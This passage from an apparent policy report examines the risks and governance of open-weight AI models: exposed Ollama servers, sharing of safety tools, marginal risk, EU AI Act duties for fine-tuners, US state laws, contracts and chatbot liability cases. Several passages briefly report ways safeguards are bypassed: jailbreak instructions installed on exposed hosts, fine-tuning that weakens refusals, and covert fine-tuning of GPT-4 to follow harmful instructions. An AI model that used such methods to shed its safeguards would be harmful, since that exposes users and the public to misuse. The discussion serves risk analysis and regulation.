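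Xu and colleagues also checked whether owners fixed five known flaws in Ollama by upgrading. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses running a version older than the fix later ran a fixed version. Newer versions spread mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones appeared. Some owners may have upgraded while moving to a new address, which would make these percentages too low. Even so, the results suggest that a provider who publishes a corrected model can't expect everyone to install it.

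SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports on a similar investigation, which found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. The 13% of hosts that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Just over 30% of the exposed hosts were in China (The Hacker News, 2026).

The two studies give different impressions of who runs these servers. Xu and colleagues found that the five networks with the most observations all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. SentinelLABS found that, by one of its classifications, 56% of hosts were on networks that include home internet providers. Part of the difference comes from how the studies counted servers. A home computer exposed for one day counts as much as a permanent cloud server in a list of hosts, but far less in a count of daily observations.

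A cloud company can warn its customers or block the exposed port, as Xu and colleagues recommend, but SentinelLABS points out that there may be nobody with similar authority over a computer in someone's home. Safer default settings would help in both places, as Padilla argues for MCP servers.

Not every exposed server is usable. *Ollama Drama* reports an earlier scan by Censys, one of the companies behind the larger investigation, in which only about 1,500 of 10,600 public hosts responded to at least one of two harmless test prompts. When a server does respond, a stranger can use the owner's computing power for free. Ollama's interface also includes commands to add and delete models, so an attacker who found the clinic's server might be able to replace the model that writes its summaries.

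SentinelLABS also found that more than 48% of hosts advertised support for tool calls, which it considers the most severe risk. However, a host can advertise this ability without being connected to a harness, files or accounts. It found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions meant to remove the model's safety restrictions, so some owners had weakened the safeguards on purpose.

The missing login is an application-layer flaw, but public weights make this kind of accident more likely because they let people run a model without the login a commercial provider would supply. Neither study collected data on how experienced the owners were, so the number of beginners among them is unknown. An expert might also open a server for a quick test and forget to close it.

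### How many people use open weights, and how far behind they are

Open-weight models are too widespread to treat as a special case. In an August 2026 report, Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes Qwen as dominant in adoption at the start of 2026, while newer Chinese competitors such as Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot had limited use. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025.

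None of these figures measures how many people use a model. One company may download the same model many times, while a single copy on a commercial server may answer requests from thousands of people. A derived model may be an experiment that nobody has used since its author published it.

Closed models' lead over open-weight models seems to have shrunk. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, cites an October 2025 Epoch AI estimate that the gap averaged around three months. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier estimate is a range across tasks and the later one is an average. The later estimate is also more than a year old, and new releases of either kind can change the gap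 quickly.

If open-weight models still lag closed ones by only a few months, keeping a dangerous ability behind a provider's account checks gives everyone else little time to prepare. A short lag also means that a clinic choosing an open-weight model for privacy gives up less quality.

Companies can also change their policy on publishing weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but kept those of its 2026 model, Muse Spark, private. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction when it published the weights of gpt-oss, though it still keeps those of its most capable models private.

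### Who gets the work

The strongest practical case for openness is that more people can work on safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) presents the conclusions of a programme involving more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy experts. It argues that outsiders can examine an open model independently and that local developers can fix problems a distant provider might overlook. For example, a company in California may not notice that its model misreads abbreviations in Danish medical notes, but a Danish clinic with the weights could retrain it.

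Openness also lets developers share safety tools. Meta offers Llama Guard, a filter that anyone can download, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope helps researchers study what happens inside its Gemma models. Some shared tools also work with closed models. PAPILLON, for example, uses a local model to rewrite a request so that private details don't reach the closed model that answers it.

Several of François's co-authors work for organisations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, so they have an interest in this view. But they acknowledge its main weakness, which is that the available tools overlap and often don't work together. This makes safety work slower and more expensive, particularly for developers who use open models, because closed models usually come with some filters already in place.

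Simple arithmetic shows what sharing can and can't save. Suppose it costs F to build a filter and a to fit and test it in one product. If N developers each do everything themselves, the total cost is:

N(F + a)

If one organisation builds the filter and publishes it, the total falls to:

F + Na

Sharing saves (N − 1)F, which may be large, but every developer still has to do the remaining work, a, which can be difficult. In the retrieval experiments, Llama Guard's success depended heavily on where the application used it, so a beginner with the same filter as an expert could get worse results by putting it in the wrong place.

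*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that safety work needs steady funding, which volunteers and poorly funded organisations can't reliably provide. It also notes that many open models are research projects that nobody prepared for use in a product. A small company that uses a free model may not realise how much of the usual safety work it has to do itself.

Inspection has limits as well. Kapoor and colleagues note that weights alone don't reveal the training data, which researchers need for some kinds of study. An outsider who suspects a backdoor can't search the training documents for it unless the provider publishes them too.

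Partnership on AI has tried to divide the work explicitly. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, describes a workshop the organization held with GitHub in April 2024. The resulting guidance lists 15 safeguards and names who should lead each one. It defines model adapters as people who fine-tune a model or otherwise change it for others to use. The table counts the safeguards for which each group has a leading role. The counts add up to more than 15 because some safeguards have more than one leader.

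| Group | Safeguards it should lead | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | 12 | Filtering training data, testing for misuse, releasing in stages |
| Application developers | 6 | Adding filters for the particular use, monitoring users |
| Model hosts | 5 | Reviewing hosted models, suspending users who break the rules |
| Model adapters | 1 | Adding safeguards for the particular use |

Providers lead most of the tasks on the list, but the guidance places eight of their twelve before or during release. After release, they can publish reports and watch public forums for signs of misuse, but they cannot directly observe private copies. Application developers have fewer tasks, but theirs continue for the life of the product.

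Model adapters lead only one safeguard and support seven others. That seems too small a role, given how easily fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A clinic that downloads a medical model damaged by an adapter's changes may assume that the original provider's safety tests still apply. Srikumar and colleagues warn that in such a chain, it can happen that no one takes responsibility. They add that responsibility is easier to trace when one company does everything from training to application, though this concentrates control.

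The two positions differ mainly on what a typical developer will do. If most developers have the time and knowledge to use shared tools, openness lets people who understand their own users make the repairs. If most don't, openness moves the work from a few well-funded providers to thousands of developers who may not do it. In the developer survey described earlier, most respondents complained of too little money, time and staff, which makes the second possibility a serious concern. However, the survey didn't compare developers who use open weights with those who use hosted models.

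### How much risk a release adds

A criminal may have other ways to get the same help, so the total harm that people could do with an open model is a poor measure of what its release changes. Kapoor and colleagues recommend asking about marginal risk, the additional risk from misuse compared with what closed models or older technology such as web search already make possible. It can be written as:

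marginal risk = R(with the open model) − R(without it)

R is the expected harm from one kind of misuse after people use their normal defences. For phishing, the comparison has to include the emails criminals could write themselves or get from a closed model, and the spam filters that would block some of those emails.

The 2024 paper "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, biological weapons and cyberattacks. It found that in most cases, existing studies didn't clearly assess marginal risk, which is the risk open models add beyond that of closed models or existing technology. It considered this risk low in some cases, such as the use of models to find software flaws automatically, based on experience with earlier technology.

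The lack of evidence for a large marginal risk doesn't show that the risk is small. The paper is also from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open-weight model, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. Their judgment about software flaws most needs revision after the break-in at Hugging Face, though OpenAI hasn't released the main model behind the break-in.

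OpenAI's study of gpt-oss used a form of this comparison, measuring the model against existing open-weight models. Such comparisons can underestimate the combined effect of many releases. If each of ten releases is 5% more capable than the last, none of them adds much, but the tenth is about 63% more capable than the model available before the first. Comparing each release with a fixed starting point as well would show this cumulative increase.

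Özcan and colleagues think it would be unwise to wait for clear evidence of serious harm, because nobody can reverse a release. A provider that keeps weights private can still publish them later, so there is good reason to release the most capable models in stages, first through a hosted service and then as weights if no serious problem appears. This argument is weaker for a model that adds little to those already available, since a delay would keep it from clinics and researchers without denying criminals much.

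Kapoor and colleagues' definition of marginal risk also covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents such as a clinic accidentally leaving a server open or installing a model whose refusals someone else has weakened. For many small applications, accidents may be the more relevant danger.

### When compulsory openness backfires

A law that requires more openness could have unintended effects on prices. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with a two-period game. A model developer chooses a fee and a level of openness, and an application developer then pays to use the model and adapts it to a product. In the second period, a rival model appears, and the application developer can switch.

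Openness here means everything that makes a model easier to adapt, including documentation and tools as well as weights. The cost of adaptation in the first period is:

C₁ = cQ₁² / (1 + η₁)

Q₁ is the amount of adaptation, η₁ is the openness of the model, and c sets the general cost level. More openness makes adaptation cheaper. But published tools also make it easier to switch to the rival, while experience with the first model makes it cheaper to stay. If k measures the value of that experience, the application developer stays when:

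kQ₁ ≥ η₁

A model developer that wants to keep its customer may charge a low fee, which encourages use and builds experience, but limit how open its model is. If the law requires full openness, the developer may be unable to keep the customer. It then has no reason to keep its fee low, so it charges as much as it can before the customer leaves.

The example in the next table applies the paper's formulas to the values behind one of its graphs, with a k of 0.26. Full openness is 1.5. Even at the low fee, kQ₁ would then reach only 1.46, so the customer would switch.

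| | Developer chooses openness | Law requires full openness |
|---|---|---|
| Openness in the first period | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| Fee in the first period | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Adaptation in the first period | 5.42 | 3.13 |
| Adaptation in the second period | 13.55 | 14.06 |
| Total welfare | 158.7 | 154.2 |

Welfare is the sum of all the companies' profits and the benefit to users. The requirement lowers it by about 3% because the higher fee discourages early adaptation, and the cheaper switch to the rival doesn't fully make up for this. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

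In this example, the requirement does harm only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the range that the paper analyses. With k at 0.25 instead of 0.26, the same requirement raises welfare from 145.4 to 154.2. This trap can also disappear if developers can use what they learned from one model when they adapt another. The result is a reason to consider how fees might change, but it is weak evidence that a particular openness law would do more harm than good.

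The result also doesn't cover safety, because the game contains no accidents or attacks. If the game were extended to count safety testing as part of adaptation, a higher fee might lead the notes company to test less. The fee pays for a service that the model's developer runs. A clinic that runs downloaded weights on its own computer may not pay that fee, so the increase wouldn't affect it, but the clinic would still have to pay for its own filters, monitoring and repairs.

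## Who is responsible in law and contract

A provider that publishes a model's weights loses practical control over them, but the law can still impose duties on that provider and on anyone who changes the model or builds it into a product. The European Union's AI Act covers all of these parties. The EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some of the rules.

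### Four roles in the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act separates AI models from AI systems, which is roughly the division between a model and the finished product. A model's provider develops it, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A system's provider does the same with a product, and a deployer uses the product at work. In the case of the clinic's notes tool, the notes company is the system's provider and the clinic is the deployer. Anyone who modifies an existing model may become the provider of the new version.

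Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that builds its own model into its own chatbot has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider. A company can also become a model provider without training anything. If an American provider clearly excludes the EU from its market, and another company builds that model into a tool for European clinics anyway, the Commission would treat the second company as the model's provider.

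The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU market.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and inform the developers who build on the model. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

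These duties began on 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### What developers learn about the model

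The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what a model provider must give developers without waiting for them to ask:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the rules on acceptable use
- technical details such as its architecture and the format of its inputs and outputs
- instructions and tools for building it into a product
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the provider selected it

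The aim is for developers to understand the model's abilities and limitations. However, the results of the provider's own evaluations are in the documentation for the authorities, not on the list for developers. The notes company could receive everything on the list and still not know how often the model misreads an abbreviation. McDermid and colleagues propose that providers describe how their models typically fail, which would give developers more useful information.

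Providers of open-source models don't have to supply either set of documents, or appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, and it requires the provider to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model.

The licence must also let anyone use, change and share the model free of charge. The Commission accepts conditions about crediting the source and sharing new versions on similar terms, but no other limits on use. A licence that forbids military use, as Meta's did, therefore seems to fail this test.

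The reasoning behind the exemption is that openness already provides transparency. This is true for a researcher who can examine the weights, but a small developer may not be able to learn much from them and might get more help from the documents that the exemption lets the provider skip.

### Whether the notes tool is high-risk

The heaviest duties for products apply to high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks throughout the product's life, check data quality, keep records, let people oversee the system, and make it accurate and secure. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.

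A product can be high-risk because product-safety law covers it or because the EU AI Act lists its use. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* explains that, for the first route, the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before it goes on sale. Medical devices are on the list of regulated products, and according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the full high-risk rules will apply to them directly.

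The notes tool's legal status depends first on whether it is a medical device. In Citeline's *AI Clinical Summarization Tools Sit In 'Regulatory Grey Area', Experts Warn*, Hugh Harvey, managing director of Hardian Health, noted that US regulators had set criteria for such tools but the EU had not. A company that assumes its tool is exempt may later learn that it needed an outside assessment.

The second route depends on how the provider intends the system to be used. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat triage of emergency patients as high-risk, while Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* reports that they exclude appointment tools and the transcription of emergency calls. If the notes company advertised its summaries as a way to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the tool would probably become high-risk. Having a doctor review each summary wouldn't change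 this. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that human involvement doesn't alter a system's purpose, and that splitting a system into parts doesn't avoid the rules.

A clinic that used an ordinary notes tool for triage, against the company's instructions, could become the system's provider and take on the provider's duties. The Act treats deployers this way when they substantially modify a system or change its purpose (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*).

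None of the high-risk rules apply yet. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because the standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

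Some transparency rules already apply. The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* reports that providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and add a machine-readable mark to generated content. Systems on the market before August 2026 need the mark from 2 December 2026. The Commission exempts standard editing such as spelling correction but counts partly generated text as generated content, so the notes company may have to mark its summaries.

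### The same tool built in three ways

The notes company could send requests to a provider's model, fine-tune an open-weight model a little, or retrain one heavily. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

| | Access through an interface | Light fine-tuning | Fine-tuning above one third |
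|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as the model's provider | The original provider | The original provider | The notes company, for the modified model |
| The company's duties for the model | None | None | Document the changes and the new data; have a copyright policy and publish a summary for that data; appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere |
| Extra duties if the original model has systemic risk | None | None | Notify the Commission; test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and secure it |
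| The company's duties for the tool | Transparency rules; also the high-risk rules, if they apply | The same, for the tool with its fine-tuned model | The same, for the tool with its retrained model |

In the third case, the company could avoid some of the documentation by publishing its model under an open-source licence, provided the model poses no systemic risk. In every case, EU data-protection law also governs what the company does with patients' notes.

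A rough calculation shows how far an ordinary developer is from the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is:

C = 6PD

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeated passes. Fine-tuning the whole model doesn't change P, so the threshold is simply:

D_new > D_original / 3

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It uses 5,000 notes of 2,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 30 million tokens, or 0.0002% of the original training. To pass one third of the original training, the company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, or about 830 million notes at three passes.

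A company that doesn't know how many operations it took to train the original model, and can't estimate the number, instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk or a third of 10²³ for any other model. The fixed threshold is usually stricter. The 8-billion-parameter model took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, so its normal threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ and its fixed threshold is only about 3.3 × 10²². Reaching even the lower threshold would require more than 100 million notes.

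Responsibility is less clear when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service, because the provider keeps the weights. The Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. The original provider might therefore remain responsible for the model even though the customer's data changed it.

### What the threshold misses

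The Commission expects few modifications to pass the threshold at present and describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking. It reasons, sensibly, that modifications on that scale will probably change a model significantly, in ways the original provider can't foresee, and that a relative threshold treats small and large models equally.

But the computing power used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of its effect on safety, since even light fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A small amount of computing can also change a model's capabilities. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study in which most techniques for improving finished models raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

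The threshold is only an indication. The Commission ultimately asks whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a drastic change that takes little compute could still count. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. For now, a notes company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals will almost certainly have no duties as a model provider. If its tool isn't high-risk, the Act doesn't require it to test the fine-tuned model for weakened refusals.

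Wang and colleagues object more generally to thresholds based on computing power. They argue that such thresholds miss harmful systems that need little computing, such as bots that spread misinformation, and cover harmless ones that need a lot, such as climate models. The Commission has largely dealt with the climate example, because its guidelines exclude models that only simulate weather or other physical systems, but the objection about harmful systems is harder to answer.

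Wang and colleagues compare such rules with the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which covered plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation instead. These methods also change a plant's genes and may be no safer, but the law didn't cover them. The researchers would rather regulate what people use AI for. They accept technical thresholds only if a risk is severe and plausible, if rules about use can't deal with it, and if the benefits outweigh the costs. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might meet those conditions, but the notes tool wouldn't.

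### American laws for the largest developers

Several American states have focused on companies that develop large models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is also aimed at these developers.

The California and New York laws put most of their duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and must report serious safety incidents. They have 72 hours to report in New York and normally 15 days in California.

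The notes company's fine-tuning, at about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, is roughly 70 million times below that level. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A summary that leaves out one patient's allergy is also far below this threshold, even if the patient dies. Application developers therefore have few or no duties under these laws, though they must still follow the rules on privacy, consumer protection and medical products.

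Wang and colleagues give examples of state proposals that mix up the two layers. The New York bill defined AI broadly enough to include software that makes predictions or decisions, yet its provisions on stolen weights were clearly meant for generative models. Conversely, a New Mexico bill covered generated content but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a credit-scoring program but hardly any sense for a large language model. A 2024 Colorado law instead set requirements for high-risk systems across many fields. A law of that kind is more likely to reach application developers.

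### What contracts and licences pass on

Where the law gives developers few duties, the contract with the model provider may matter more. Williams and colleagues note that an indemnity clause, a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages, can favour either side. They also cite OpenAI's disclaimers of liability for changes customers make.

In its business terms of November 2023, OpenAI agreed to defend customers against claims that its service infringed someone's intellectual property, and customers agreed to cover OpenAI for claims arising from the applications they built. OpenAI's total liability was generally limited to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months.

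Suppose the notes company pays $20,000 a year under similar terms, and an omitted allergy leads to a claim for $500,000. Even if the model caused the omission, the company could normally recover no more than $20,000 from the provider. If the patient sued the provider as well, the notes company might have to pay for the provider's defence. The contract determines which company finally pays, but it can't stop the patient, who never signed it, from suing the provider.

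An open-weight licence can leave the developer with even less protection. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The licence provides the model "as is", without any warranty, and generally excludes liability for damage. A developer may offer its own customers a warranty, but must then indemnify the contributors against any resulting claims. Anyone who distributes modified files must mark them as changed, but the licence doesn't require safety tests.

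These terms give the provider little financial reason to prevent failures in its customers' products, although it may still want to protect its reputation. They give the developer a strong reason, but only if it reads and understands the contract. A small developer usually can't negotiate the terms, and it may not have enough money or insurance to pay a large claim. The injured patient could then receive no compensation, even though the contract is clear about who owes it.

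### An airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered who was responsible for a chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to a page on the airline's website, they couldn't apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund.

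Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

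The decision shows that a business can't expect to escape liability by blaming its software. Moffatt sued only the airline, so the case doesn't show how a court would divide the loss between the business and its suppliers. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

### Google as a supplier of components

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question that the Canadian case left open. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had been using the chatbot app Character.AI, killed himself. She also sued Google, where the app's founders had worked on language models. She claimed, among other things, that Google had supplied a component of a defective product.

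Under American law, a component supplier normally isn't liable for harm caused by the finished product. Wang and colleagues explain that a supplier can be liable if the component is defective or if it took a substantial part in building the component into the product.

In May 2025, the federal judge refused to dismiss the component claim. She found that the complaint's allegations, if true, supported the inference that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided the app's makers. She let the product-liability claims proceed over the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. Google denied responsibility and said it hadn't designed or managed the app.

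At that stage of a case, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore didn't establish that Google had helped integrate the models, that the app was defective or that it had caused the death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The case is weak evidence about the liability of an ordinary provider that rents out a model and never sees its customers' code, because Garcia alleged that Google was much more closely involved.

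Wang and colleagues think that the component rule will be difficult to apply to language models. A screw is still recognisable inside a machine, but fine-tuning changes the model itself. If a fine-tuned notes tool presents a lethal dose as normal for a patient, a court may have to work out whether the original weights, the new training or the company's instructions caused the mistake, which could make lawsuits long and expensive. They also point out that liability usually depends on whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and a provider can't foresee every use of a general model. But they don't think this should excuse providers altogether, since the few companies at the top of the supply chain have a lot of control over what everyone else can build.

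### Three ways to regulate developers who change models

Williams and colleagues ask what governments should do about developers who modify other companies' models. They compare three options, which a government could also combine:

| Option | Possible duties | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the developers directly | Registering, testing the modified model, reporting incidents | There are too many of them to supervise; small companies bear the highest relative cost; developers may lack the information they need |
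| Make the original providers reduce the risk | Checking customers, limiting fine-tuning, watching for misuse | Providers can't predict every change; they may forbid too much; many measures are impractical for open weights |
| Add no new duties | Clearer liability rules, voluntary guidance | Courts act slowly and after the harm; companies may ignore guidance |

The most obvious difficulty with the first option is the number of developers. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. If a large share of such developers had to prove their models were safe, there might not be enough specialists to write or check the reports.

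The second option involves far fewer companies, but it would increase their power over everyone who builds on their models. A provider facing fines for its customers' changes might ban fine-tuning or store customers' conversations for long periods. It could still miss some dangerous changes. Researchers have secretly used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions. If a rule covered only the original developer, a company might avoid it by setting up a subsidiary to do the forbidden training.

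With the third option, an injured person would have to prove that a developer was careless and that this caused the harm, usually without access to the model or its records. Voluntary guidance is quicker to introduce. For example, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an organisation take on a safety task if it has enough information and ability to do something useful, or much more than others in the chain. Under this principle, the provider would test the model for jailbreaks and the notes company would test how it reads doctors' abbreviations. But nobody has to follow the guidance, and two companies may each think the other is better placed to do a task.

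Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original providers, then regulating some developers directly if modified models cause enough harm. They acknowledge that there are surprisingly few confirmed examples of such harm, possibly because reports seldom mention whether anyone had modified the model. This order also fits the game-theory result that weak rules applied only to application developers can lead a provider to do less about safety.

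They sketch how direct rules might eventually work. The rules would cover a developer only if the original model was already regulated and the developer either knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way or had another reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. That developer would then register with the authorities and show either that the risk hadn't risen too far or that it had taken measures against it.

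This test improves on the EU's threshold because it would cover someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals, no matter how little computing power that took. But a developer who weakens them by accident, and has no reason to suspect it, would again fall outside the rules. The information that Williams and colleagues want providers to share could close part of this gap. If a provider had warned the notes company that fine-tuning can damage refusals and supplied a test for it, the company could not easily claim that it had no reason to check.
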